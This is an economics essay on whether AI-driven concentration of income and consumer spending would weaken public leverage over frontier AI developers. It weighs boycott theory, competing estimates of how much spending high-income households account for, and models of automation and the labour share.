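# Does Concentrated Consumer Spending Weaken Public Leverage over AI Developers?

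## How spending gives the public a hold on companies

Customers exert consumer pressure when they try to change how a company behaves by changing what they buy. Campaigners have used it against bus companies, grape growers and clothing brands, and now use it against AI developers. Early in 2026, many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app after its maker, OpenAI, struck a deal with the US Department of War, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott of all generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, because he believed neither the laboratories nor the government had a serious plan for its risks.

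Campaigns like these assume that AI companies need ordinary people's money, and that may not last. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list boycotts among the ways people deliberately steer the economy, and argue that AI could weaken them. If machines do most of the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and human consumers have comparatively less to spend or withhold. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question is whether the public would lose its hold on them if AI moved income and spending to fewer people.

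### Exit and voice

Discussions of customer power usually start with *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman. When a firm's product gets worse, a customer can stop buying, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit reduces revenue directly, but managers have to guess why customers left. Customers who complain give a reason, but complaining takes effort and managers can ignore it.

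A company may learn little when a customer cancels a chatbot subscription without saying why. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports card data showing that the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year. Leaving is easy, but with that many people cancelling for ordinary reasons, managers will struggle to spot a protest unless the people leaving announce it.

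A boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a company's products in order to win a concession, meaning a change in conduct in the direction that critics demanded. Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, since boycotters leave, give their reason and offer to come back. But Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, count boycotts as exit, alongside divestment (selling a company's shares), and keep "voice" for engagement with the company. In a buycott, people deliberately buy from a company to reward its conduct.

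### Why a threat can work before anyone leaves

Leverage is the ability to make a company change a decision by threatening it with a loss. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) worked out when the threat alone is enough. They turned Hirschman's scheme into a game between a government and a citizen, but the reasoning also applies to a company and its customers.

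Take an invented supermarket chain that starts selling its customers' shopping records to insurers, which earns it $10 million a year. A group of shoppers objects. Set the value of the disputed practice at 1, both for the chain that gains it and for the shoppers who lose their privacy. Let L be what the chain earns by keeping the group's custom, E what the shoppers get from going elsewhere (with 0 for staying and putting up with it), and c the cost of complaining. The possible endings are these:

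| What happens | Shoppers get | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| They leave without complaining | E | 1 |
| They stay and say nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| They complain and the chain gives way | 1 − c | L |
| They complain, the chain ignores them, they leave | E − c | 1 |
| They complain, the chain ignores them, they stay | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game means working backwards from the end. Shoppers whose complaint has failed will leave only if E is above 0, meaning some other shop suits them better than staying on the new terms. If no such shop exists, the managers can ignore the complaint and keep both the practice and the customers. If one does exist, ignoring the complaint leaves the chain with 1, while giving in leaves it with L. So the managers give in only when L is greater than 1, which means the group must bring in more than $10 million of profit a year.

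Customers therefore need a credible way out, and the company has to depend on them. Clark and colleagues point out that people often forget the second condition. Firms respond to customers who can leave only if they need those customers, though a reader of Hirschman might conclude that firms always respond. The game also shows how a company might never make a concession it would have been willing to make. If the alternative is very attractive, or complaining is very burdensome, customers leave without putting the demand to the managers.

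Spending affects the game through L. Suppose the amount the objecting shoppers bring in drops from $15 million to $8 million as their incomes fall. Managers who would have given way before now will not. A fall from $30 million to $15 million would not change this decision, because the group would still be worth more to the company than the practice. The group can therefore lose its leverage suddenly or not at all, depending on what is at stake for the company.

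Clark and colleagues then add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. If citizens can leave and the government depends on them, it never takes it. In the supermarket example, the managers foresee the trouble and never sell the records. When leverage is most effective, then, researchers have no complaint, boycott or reversal to count. Visible boycotts come disproportionately from cases where managers misjudged their customers or did not need them, or where customers wrongly believed the managers needed them.

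Quiet customers are equally hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues use East Germany as their example. For decades most East Germans appeared loyal, and observers thought the regime was fairly independent of them. When the border between Hungary and Austria opened in May 1989, East Germans gained a way to leave, and they filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. The regime gave way, which showed that it had depended on its citizens even while they were quiet.

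The model assumes that citizens already act together, which leaves out a large difficulty, as the paper acknowledges. A single household is worth almost nothing to a national supermarket chain or to OpenAI. L is large only for a group whose members would really leave together, and each member can hope that the others will bear the inconvenience. Broccardo and colleagues likewise find that an individual's incentives to join an exit campaign differ from what would be best for society. The model therefore gives something like an upper limit on the leverage that comes from spending alone.

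### Lost sales and bad publicity

Two kinds of pressure can make the supermarket chain stop selling the records. In the sales channel, shoppers move to a rival, revenue falls, and the managers end the practice to win them back. In the reputation channel, everyone keeps shopping there, but newspapers run the story for weeks, a pension fund sells its shares, job applicants withdraw and the data regulator opens an inquiry. The managers end the practice when they decide that it costs more than it earns.

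How much the critics spend matters far more in the sales channel than it does when the pressure comes from bad publicity. Let R be the damage from bad publicity that continues until the chain gives way. If the shoppers stay whatever happens, the managers compare L with 1 + L − R, and give way when R is greater than 1. L cancels out, so what the critics spend is irrelevant, and people who have never set foot in the shop can add to R as much as its best customers. The publicity does have to last, though, because a single bad week that the chain suffers whether or not it gives way is no reason to give way.

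This channel has become more important, at least in how campaigners plan. In *Consumer Boycotts* (1999), the psychologist Monroe Friedman documented how American boycott organisers shifted their emphasis from cutting sales to getting news coverage of their criticism. If spending became concentrated among fewer people, the sales channel would weaken immediately for everyone else. The reputation channel might weaken less, but it still depends partly on money, because some investors sell when they expect customers to leave later. If those investors stop believing that these customers matter, R shrinks too.

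### Money votes and ballots

Economists have long compared buying to voting. Ludwig von Mises, in *Human Action* (1949), described the consumer as the captain whose orders businessmen must obey, and cited the idea of the market as a democracy "in which every penny gives a right to cast a ballot". He admitted that the rich cast more of these votes, but argued that in a pure market economy people become rich by serving consumers well, so the inequality results from earlier voting. Whether or not this justifies their wealth, they still have more votes. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 households do 60% of the spending. If the other 80 opposed the supermarket selling customer data and those 20 supported it, the 80 would win an election on the issue, even though they account for only 40% of the spending.

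Mises also thought that markets treat minorities better than elections do. He argued that a losing vote has no direct effect on policy, whereas every penny spent affects production. Publishers, for example, print poetry for a few readers as well as detective stories for many. This suggests that households with a shrinking share of spending would lose some of their influence but not all of it. The argument fits products better than conduct. A bakery can bake several kinds of bread, but a company deciding whether to sell a weapon system or release a dangerous model makes one decision for all its customers, and the group that spends less may get nothing.

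Here, "ordinary households" means the 80% of households below the top fifth by income. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, uses the same cutoff in figures reported by Fortune (2026), which put the top fifth in the United States at roughly $200,000 a year and up. The cutoff is arbitrary, and it counts a household earning $190,000 as ordinary, but it separates a large majority of the population from the group whose spending attracts most of the attention. How far spending has already concentrated in that top group is disputed. Axios' *Economists are questioning the K-shaped narrative* (2026) reported that some economists think the popular story claims more than the data support.

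### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI and consumer power comes down to four claims:

1. Consumer pressure can change what frontier developers do.
2. Ordinary households supply enough of the developers' money for their pressure to count.
3. AI would shift income and spending to fewer people.
4. No other lever would make up the loss.

If all four are true, AI would leave most people with less leverage over the companies that build it. This argument is narrower than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where Kulveit and colleagues put less weight on boycotts than on the everyday influence of human demand, and worry about economic power passing to AI systems as well as to a small group of people. The narrower argument is easier to check. If boycotts have never changed an AI company's behavior, or if households already supply too little of its revenue to matter, the argument fails,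 but not in a reassuring way, because concentration would take away little leverage only if the public had little to begin with.

The most obvious evidence that consumer pressure works would come from what companies did after boycotts, preferably compared with similar companies that faced none. Timing and sales figures would help show whether companies were responding to lost sales or to damage to their reputation. A concession made while sales were steady suggests concern about reputation. Because successful threats often leave no public record, internal documents and managers' accounts of plans they dropped would be more useful than another count of public campaigns.

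A developer's accounts can partly show whether households supply enough of its money. Household revenue is what individuals pay the developer directly, mostly through subscriptions, and the share of it that comes from the lower 80% also matters. Much of the rest is usage-based revenue, which comes mostly from businesses and depends on how much they use the models. Some of that money may still come indirectly from households. In *Human Action*, Mises argued that shops pass consumers' orders back to their suppliers, and the same could be true of an online retailer that buys AI to serve its shoppers. Economists call this derived demand. It keeps a developer dependent on household spending but makes a boycott harder to direct at that developer, because shoppers would have to know which retailers use which model, and the retailers would have to care enough to switch.

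The prediction about income depends first on the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work rather than ownership of capital. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% in the United States, and argue that if it fell, households would lose purchasing power unless governments redistributed on an unprecedented scale. So evidence on taxes, benefits and share ownership matters as much as evidence on jobs. Income and spending can also diverge for a time, because people save and borrow. And households could become richer in absolute terms while their share of national income shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the supermarket game, being richer does not protect households if the profits from disputed conduct grow faster than their spending.

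Votes, laws, local permits, workers, investors and large corporate customers could replace consumer pressure. Cases in which one of these stopped or changed a developer's plans would count against the fourth premise. It also matters whether AI would weaken them at the same time. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, argues that governments would become far less responsive to citizens once most of their revenue came from AI capital rather than from workers, and compares them to states that depend on oil. Oil states differ a great deal in how they treat their people, so the comparison is only limited evidence. But a form of pressure that depends on people's wages or taxes would be a poor substitute for one that depends on their spending.

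## How much of consumer spending comes from high-income households

Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of Americans by income did 49.2% of the country's consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share in data going back to 1989, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). The main official survey puts the share at 22.9%. A gap this large makes it hard to work out how much spending ordinary households could withhold from a company.

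Stories about the figure usually also mention the "K-shaped economy," in which spending by high-income households rises like the upper arm of a K while everyone else's flattens or falls. *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?* (Horwich, 2026), a review of the data for the Minneapolis Fed, traces the term to the aftermath of the pandemic and notes that it was widespread by 2025. The K describes how each group's spending grows, whereas "nearly half" is the top tenth's share of spending at one point in time. The top tenth could account for half of all spending without its share having changed in thirty years, and a K could appear in a country where its share is only a quarter. The current level determines how much spending the lower 80% could withhold today, and the trend determines whether they will have less to withhold later.

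### Spending as what is left after saving

Zandi, at Moody's, infers what rich households spend from their income and saving, without observing their purchases. He starts with the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the Federal Reserve asks families every three years what they own and earn. He combines it with the Fed's quarterly accounts of money flowing into and out of financial assets to estimate how much each income group saves. He then subtracts that saving from the group's disposable income and counts the rest as spending.

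Because this method calculates spending by subtracting saving from disposable income, an error in either figure carries over to spending. Suppose a group has an estimated $100 billion of disposable income and saves an estimated $10 billion, which leaves $90 billion of spending. If the group actually saved $25 billion, or if the income estimate missed $15 billion of taxes, it spent only $75 billion.

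Moody's made a mistake of this kind by not accounting for taxes. Hoham and Yang of the Dallas Fed corrected it in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* by deducting each household's taxes before calculating income shares. After Moody's changed its method to account for taxes, its estimate of the top tenth's share of spending in 2025 was 45.8%, according to a 2026 Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives. Hoham and Yang estimate that the top fifth did 57% of spending on average between 2020 and mid-2025, almost identical to Moody's average of 57.2% for the 2020s. Because both estimates use the same method and survey, the match is weak evidence that either is right.

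The method was originally used to estimate how much the stock market boom had raised spending. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, came up with the idea in the late 1990s, and two Fed economists applied it in 2001.

### Levy's ceiling

Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, disputed the "nearly half" figure without using spending data. The top tenth probably receives about half of income before tax, but it pays higher tax rates. By most estimates, its share of disposable income (income after taxes and benefits) is between 30% and 37%. People with high incomes also save a larger share of their income, so their share of spending must be lower still.

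The arithmetic is short. Let y be the top tenth's share of disposable income, s the fraction of that income it saves, and S the fraction that all households together save. Then:

top tenth's share of spending = y × (1 − s) / (1 − S)

If the top tenth saves more than average, s is larger than S, so the fraction is below 1 and the spending share is smaller than y.

For y, Equitable Growth (2026), in *U.S. income data for 2024*, gives 36%, the highest level in a series that starts in 2000. For S, 5% is a fair round number. Gindelsky and Martin (2024), in *The Polarization of Personal Saving*, put the national saving rate at 3% in 2022 and about 6% on average over twenty years. The top tenth's own saving rate is the uncertain part. A Kansas City Fed paper, *What explains the decline in r∗?*, found that within each generation the top tenth saves 10 to 20 percentage points more of its income. The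 Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, has a far higher estimate of 46.6% for 2023, in data that BEA (2026) released. Putting these into the formula gives:

| If the top tenth saves | its share of spending is |
|---|---|
| 5% of its income, like everyone else | 36% |
| 11%, or 10 points more than the rest | 34% |
| 18%, or 20 points more than the rest | 31% |
| 46.6%, the BEA estimate | 20% |
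| −21%, spending well beyond its income | 46% |

To reach the Moody's figure, then, the top tenth would have to spend about $121 for every $100 of disposable income, year after year.

This is possible because official disposable income leaves out capital gains. Someone who sells $1 million of shares and spends the money on a yacht adds $1 million to spending and nothing to disposable income, so their measured saving is very negative. Horwich adds that people with large holdings can also borrow against them. Zandi relies on this mechanism when he argues that rising share prices have driven spending by high-income households.

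But the top tenth as a whole would need to draw down or borrow against assets worth a fifth of its yearly income, net of what its other members save. There is also evidence against such heavy spending from wealth. In a note on the years after the Great Recession, the Federal Reserve (2025) found that consumer spending responds less to changes in wealth when high-income people hold it. Levy's argument doesn't prove that the share is below 36%, but it makes a share near half very hard to believe.

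The top fifth's estimated share of spending also exceeds its share of disposable income. It received 47.9% of disposable income in 2022, according to BEA figures that Gindelsky and Martin reproduce, but Moody's and the Dallas Fed both estimate that it does more than 55% of spending. Part of the gap comes from different measures of income. The top fifth gets about 60% of income in the Survey of Consumer Finances, but 52.8% before tax in BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income* for 2024. Even with 60% of income, a 57% share of spending leaves only three percentage points to account for the group's heavier taxes and higher saving combined.

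### Asking households what they spend

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures household spending directly through its Consumer Expenditure Survey. Interviewers question about 20,000 households on large and regular purchases, and about 11,000 keep diaries of small ones. In 2024 the top tenth of households by pre-tax income accounted for 22.9% of spending, down from 23.5% in 2014. The average household in that group spent $179,513 in 2024, according to FRED's *Expenditures*, a data series hosted by the St. Louis Fed, and the average in the next tenth was $121,317. Together the two groups accounted for about 38% of all spending.

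The survey now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the accounts include health care that employers and the government pay for. Respondents also have trouble recalling much of their spending, including gambling losses, alcohol and media subscriptions. Even after adding the health spending and other missing items, BLS statisticians could account for only 77% of the national total in 2022. Coverage was 78% for groceries, 42% for recreation services and 37% for clothing.

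Underreporting distorts the shares because it is uneven, with the largest gaps in things that the rich buy more of. Gindelsky and Martin estimate that the top tenth of households by income accounts for 16% of grocery spending, 22% of clothing and 27.5% of recreation services. Underreporting of clothes and holidays therefore makes the top tenth's share of total spending look smaller than it is.

The survey also misses rich people themselves, who are the least willing to discuss their money with an interviewer. Hoham and Yang found that the top fifth receives about 47% of all income in the Consumer Expenditure Survey, against 60% in the Fed's survey, which makes an effort to include the wealthy. The Consumer Expenditure Survey doesn't capture spending by households that never answer, so its 22.9% figure for the top tenth is almost certainly too low.

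### Scaling the survey up to national totals

BLS has tried to correct some of this in a prototype series that divides total national consumer spending among households. Statisticians match each kind of purchase in the survey to a category in the national accounts, fill in what the survey leaves out, and scale each category up to its official total. On this measure, the top tenth of households accounted for 25.7% of spending in 2023 and 26.3% in 2000.

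Horwich presents those numbers as shares for the top tenth by income, but BLS's *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* ranks households by spending, adjusted for household size. The adjustment divides spending by the square root of the number of people in the household, so a family of four that spends $120,000 ranks level with a single person who spends $60,000. The top tenth may therefore include a retired couple running down their savings and leave out a surgeon who saves most of her pay. Ranking by spending also gives the top group a larger share, because it puts the biggest spenders in that group. Gindelsky and Martin found that in 2017 the top tenth accounted for 27.6% of spending when households were ranked by spending and 21.4% when they were ranked by income. For the top fifth, the figures were 41.1% and 35.5%.

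Scaling also can't recover spending by top households that the survey missed. When statisticians scale up clothing, for example, they assume that the missing purchases follow the same pattern as the reported ones. To allow for missing big spenders, they adjust the top 5% using a Pareto distribution, a curve that economists often use for the upper end of incomes. Under this distribution, average spending above a chosen threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so a smaller α means more extreme spending. BLS set α at 2, partly on judgement, which makes the average twice the threshold. With α at 1.7, the average would be about 2.4 times the threshold, and Gindelsky and Martin report that the top 1%'s share of all spending would rise by more than three percentage points. There are no tax records of spending that could show which value is right.

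The version that ranks by income, which BEA and BLS produce jointly, takes its income data from one survey and its spending data from another. The researchers assign each household in the income survey the spending of a similar household in the spending survey, always from the same tenth of incomes. This leads to some strange results. In 2017 the bottom tenth spent more than twice its income, and the top 1% spent an average of $222,249, less than the $245,219 average for the top 5%. The matching may explain the second result, since a household with an income of $2 million can be assigned the spending of one with $250,000.

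Some of those low-income households are students or pensioners living on money that official income leaves out. Others probably aren't poor. Gindelsky and Martin examined households in the bottom fifth by income in the spending survey. Among the highest spenders, 59% were headed by a graduate and 72% owned their home, compared with 7.5% and 33% of the lowest spenders. The researchers suspect a lot of unreported income. If some of these households belong near the top, the joint series counts their spending in the wrong group, and its estimate for the top fifth is too low.

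### The top fifth and everyone else

The lower 80% of households matter most for consumer leverage, and the measures differ on whether they do most of the spending. The table's Consumer Expenditure Survey figures combine the survey's published share for the top tenth with the average spending of the top two tenths. The latest Moody's figure comes from *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026).

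| Measure | Period | Top fifth | Lower 80% | Top fifth in earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Year to early 2026 | 60% | 40% | 50% before the dot-com bubble |
| Hoham and Yang | 2020 to mid-2025 | 57% | 43% | 53% in the 1990s |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey | 2024 | 38% | 62% | 39% in 2014 |
| BLS prototype, ranked by spending | 2022 | 41% | 59% | 42% in 2004 |
| BEA and BLS joint series, ranked by income | 2017 | 36% | 64% | Roughly stable since 2004 |

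On every measure, the lower 80% of households do at least two-fifths of consumer spending, and the average household in the top fifth spends more than twice as much as the average household below it. The ratio is 2.2 in the joint series and six in the Moody's figures. The claim that the top tenth does nearly half of consumer spending depends entirely on the Moody's method. So does the claim that the top fifth does most of it, since Hoham and Yang use a version of the same method.

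The true shares probably lie between the survey figures and the income ceiling, which would put the top tenth at a quarter to a third of spending and the top fifth at around 40% to 48%. The lower 80% would still account for a little more than half of spending. Large capital gains could push the top shares higher, but only extraordinary gains would bring the lower 80% down to the 40% in the Moody's data.

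### Whether the share has grown over decades

Zandi has largely conceded the argument about the level of spending by high-income households. He told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the top tenth doing 45% of spending, but that he would strongly defend the view that the shares of the top tenth and the top fifth have risen significantly over the past 30 to 35 years. This defense is reasonable if the method's bias is constant, because a method that always overstates the top fifth's share by ten points still measures the change in that share correctly.

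The bias may not be constant, though. Hoham and Yang used nearly the same method with the tax correction and found a rise of four points since the 1990s, from 53% to 57%. The Moody's series has risen by ten points since the years before the dot-com bubble. The periods don't match exactly, but a trend that shrinks this much after a modest change in method isn't very reliable. Income data also make a large rise since 2000 hard to explain. According to Equitable Growth, the top tenth's share of pre-tax income grew by only 2.1 points between 2000 and 2024, so most of any large increase in its spending share would have to come from lower saving or capital gains.

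Other sources show almost no change. The top fifth's share of spending has barely moved in 35 years in the Consumer Expenditure Survey, and has fallen slightly since 2000 in the BLS prototype. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* reports that the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics found the wealthiest households had accounted for a roughly stable 40% of spending for 25 years.

Still, the survey's flat trend is not strong evidence of stability, because the survey has trouble reaching the rich. If their spending grew faster than everyone else's while more of them stopped answering, the survey could miss the change. Gindelsky and Martin cite the economists Mark Aguiar and Mark Bils, who examined how high-income households had shifted their budgets from necessities to luxuries and concluded that spending inequality had tracked income inequality much more closely than the raw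 survey suggested. A rise of a few percentage points in the high-income share of spending since the 1990s fits the evidence better than a rise of ten points or no rise at all.

### The K since the pandemic

Evidence for the last few years is more direct, because researchers can follow card payments and shopping panels almost as they happen. The New York Fed's *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) uses the largest source, a panel of 200,000 people from the market research firm Numerator. Between January 2023 and March 2026, inflation-adjusted retail spending rose by about 7.6% for households earning more than $125,000, about 3% for those earning $40,000 to $125,000, and just over 1% for those earning less. Much of the gap opened in 2023, shortly after many pandemic subsidies ended. For most of the period from 2018 to early 2022, spending grew faster among lower-income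 groups.

A reader objected that fixed income brackets would produce this pattern automatically, since the top bracket has no upper limit. The economists replied that grouping people by income percentile instead gave similar results over such short periods. They also pointed out that people who move into a higher bracket tend to lower its average. The panel captures less of the spending of the highest-income households, because they spend more on things that Numerator covers poorly, such as private education and expensive restaurants.

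Prices account for some of the divergence. Before adjusting for inflation, Horwich found only a subtle gap in the New York Fed data, with spending since 2020 up 29% for low-income households and 36% for high-income ones. The companion post, Liberty Street Economics' *Explaining the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), reports that the wealth of high-income households has grown fastest and that low-income households have faced higher inflation since 2023. Low-income households are therefore spending more but buying hardly any more than before.

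Two other Fed economists found much the same in a payments survey, reported in *K-shaped Economy or Not?* (Routh and Shy, 2026). Both the top two fifths and the bottom three spent more between 2021 and 2025, but spending by the top two fifths grew substantially faster, including on groceries and other necessities. Bank of America saw no widening gap among its card customers until mid-2025. According to PYMNTS's *Households Navigate Higher Costs With Smarter Spending*, those customers' spending in January 2026 was up 2.5% on the year for high-income households, 1.0% for middle-income and 0.3% for low-income, a pattern Horwich calls more of an E than a K.

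The K shape is much more pronounced in the Moody's data. In Zandi's figures, the top tenth's spending rose 62% between the third quarters of 2020 and 2025, nearly twice the growth of any other group. Starting in 2020 exaggerates the contrast, because rich households had cut back unusually hard during the pandemic, when they couldn't eat out or go to shows, and some of the growth since then is a return to normal. In the BLS prototype, the top fifth's share fell from 40.6% in 2019 to 39.7% in 2020, then rose to 41.3% in 2021.

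Not every source shows a K-shaped pattern, with spending growing faster among richer households than poorer ones. In the Consumer Expenditure Survey, the poorest fifth raised its spending by nearly 4% in 2024, more than any other fifth, while the top tenth spent slightly less than the year before. At the payments company Stripe, the share of payments from high-income postcodes rose during 2025 and then lost the whole gain in the first two months of 2026. By August the spending gap between rich and poor seemed to be narrowing more generally, according to *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026). Economists warned that the use of credit might be hiding the real trend. If poorer households are borrowing to keep up their spending, it will later fall as they repay.

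Even when high-income households' spending clearly grows faster than everyone else's, their share of the total rises slowly. If a high-income group accounts for 40% of spending, and its spending grows by 7.6% over slightly more than three years, as in the New York Fed panel, while everyone else's grows by 2.5%, its share rises to about 41%. The same gap in growth would have to continue uninterrupted for roughly 26 years before the group accounted for half of spending.

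## Whether AI would concentrate income and spending further

At the pace of the last three years, high-income households would take decades to account for half of American consumer spending. AI could speed this up by shifting income away from wages, which most households live on. When a company pays for AI instead of a worker, the money goes to the owners of the models, chips and data centres, and far fewer people own those than have jobs.

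AI would concentrate spending further only if several conditions hold. AI has to replace paid work faster than people find other work, or the labour share won't fall. Companies have to pass what they save on wages to their owners as profit instead of to customers as lower prices. Ownership has to stay about as narrow as it is now, and governments have to leave the resulting distribution of income in place. Finally, the owners have to spend what they receive, since money they save doesn't add to their consumer spending.

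### How far a smaller labour share would cut ordinary incomes

Suppose the lower 80% of households earn 55% of all labour income and 10% of all capital income. With a labour share of 60%, they receive 0.55 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 37% of national income. If the labour share falls to 30%, they receive 0.55 × 30 + 0.10 × 70 = 23.5%. This could happen without pay cuts. If total wages stayed the same while profits grew until national income had doubled, the labour share would halve, and the income of the lower 80% would rise by 27% even as their share of the total fell.

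These invented inputs are close to what the data suggest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American wealth at 0.75 and that of publicly traded shares at well over 0.9. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If the 80% of people who own least hold a fraction b of an asset, its Gini coefficient can be at most 1 − 0.8b. They therefore hold at most 12.5% of all shares if the coefficient for shares is 0.9, and at most 31% of all wealth, including houses, if the coefficient for wealth is 0.75.

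Their part of labour income follows by subtraction. The lower 80% receive about 40% of income in the Survey of Consumer Finances and 47% in the national accounts. Pairing the lower total with the figure for shares, and the higher total with the figure for all wealth, gives the same answer both times: at a labour share of 60%, they earn about 58% of labour income. Their share of all income would then change like this:

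| Labour share | If people own capital as they own shares | If people own capital as they own all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 35% | 45% |
| 30% | 26% | 39% |
| 0% | 13% | 31% |

This estimate is rough, because both income totals include some government benefits and the Gini coefficients are based on ranking people by wealth rather than income. But the kind of capital clearly matters as much as the labour share. Trammell and Patel expect the gains to go to corporate capital, which would make the middle column more realistic. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy into these companies.

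### Taxes, transfers and saving

Taxes already raise the lower 80%'s share of personal income, but only from about 47% to 52%. Governments would have to do far more to offset a fall in the labour share to 30%. In the middle column, that fall cuts the lower 80%'s share of income from 40% to 26%. Taxing all capital income at 29% and dividing the revenue equally among all households would bring their share back to 40%. A flat tax on all income, with the revenue divided the same way, would need a rate of about 26% to achieve the same result. Either tax would come on top of existing ones.

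Rates like these are familiar, but capital is hard to tax because its owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel compare two countries that start with equal capital, one of which raises its tax on capital. If investors earn 5% a year and put all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much capital in about a decade. At returns of 100% a year, which Trammell and Patel consider possible in an automated economy, this takes one year. They conclude that a progressive tax on capital would need international agreement.

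Korinek and Lockwood (2025) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI could erode wages and human consumption, the two things that modern states mainly tax. Revenue could then shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. They suggest relying more on consumption taxes while people still do most of the buying. In the longer term, they add in *The future of tax policy* (2026), it may become desirable to tax the resources that AI systems themselves accumulate.

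If the top fifth of households save more as their share of income grows, the other 80% can keep roughly the same share of consumer spending even as consumer spending shrinks relative to the economy. If the lower 80% spend everything they get and the top fifth saves 20% of its income, a fall in the lower 80%'s share of income from 40% to 26% cuts their share of consumer spending from 45% to 31%. But if the top fifth also starts saving half of its income, the lower 80% still do 42% of consumer spending, and companies that sell to households would see little change in who their customers are. Total consumer spending, however, would fall from 88% of income to 63%, with the rest going into investments such as data centres.

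### What economic models predict

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can do. Their model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Tasks that need the least computing are automated first. The economy needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one kind holds back the rest.

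Suppose machines can supply 60 units of work and people 40, and the economy needs equal amounts of every task. If machines can do half the tasks, some machine capacity goes unused because there are too few people to do the rest, so wages are high. If machines can do 70% of the tasks, there is too little human-only work to employ everyone, and some people have to do jobs that machines can also do. Workers then earn no more than it would cost to use machines in their place. The threshold between these two cases is 60% of tasks. Investment in machines can raise it. With 160 units of machine capacity and the same 40 units of human work, people stay scarce until machines can do 80% of tasks.

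Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More each year, but never everything | They rise forever, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse much sooner |
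| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economy eventually grows by 18% a year in the baseline AGI case, and the labour share falls steeply. In the last scenario, people temporarily lose much of their buying power. Korinek and Suh also find that when workers have different skills, a shrinking group of superstars can earn ever more while automation devalues most other workers' labour. Income can therefore concentrate through wages as well as ownership.

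Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages but more pessimistic about the labour share. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing capacity grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. A person's wage settles at or below the value of the computing needed to replace them. The labour share goes to zero because that value doesn't keep rising with the economy.

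Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Some workers could always form a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient market they work in the AGI economy only if they earn at least as much there. The proof covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose badly. It also starts from an economy with no computing, where workers receive everything they produce. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers begin with machines that make their labour more valuable, and they can lose that advantage. A zone without AGI would have to bid against the AGI economy for machines, land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails when other resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to expand their supply.

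By Restrepo's own numbers, a labour share of zero also seems a long way off. He values human work by multiplying billions of people by the computing power of a brain, which he puts at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. The total is negligible beside the 10⁵⁴ that computers might reach in the very long run. But he estimates the total capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹, while eight billion brains come to at least 8 × 10²⁴. Computing capacity would have to double between 13 and 23 times to match the brains, and his formula guarantees a labour share below half only beyond that point. The fall could come earlier if AI needs much less computing than a brain for the same work, as is already true of arithmetic.

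Trammell and Patel argue that saving by the rich used to limit inequality because it raised wages. As hammers became more plentiful, each hammer became less valuable and each worker more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Once robots can build and run other robots, saving would no longer limit inequality in this way. If all income came from capital and everyone saved at the same rate, the Gini coefficient of income might settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest on record, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. If the rich also saved more and earned higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

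Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every job, or the return on new capital must stay high enough to attract savings however much capital already exists. He estimates that savers want a return of at least 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. Rapid progress makes that return harder to achieve, because a chip has to earn back its cost quickly if next year's model will make it obsolete. Albrecht thinks capital's share could plausibly rise to 50%, 60% or even 70% and then stop.

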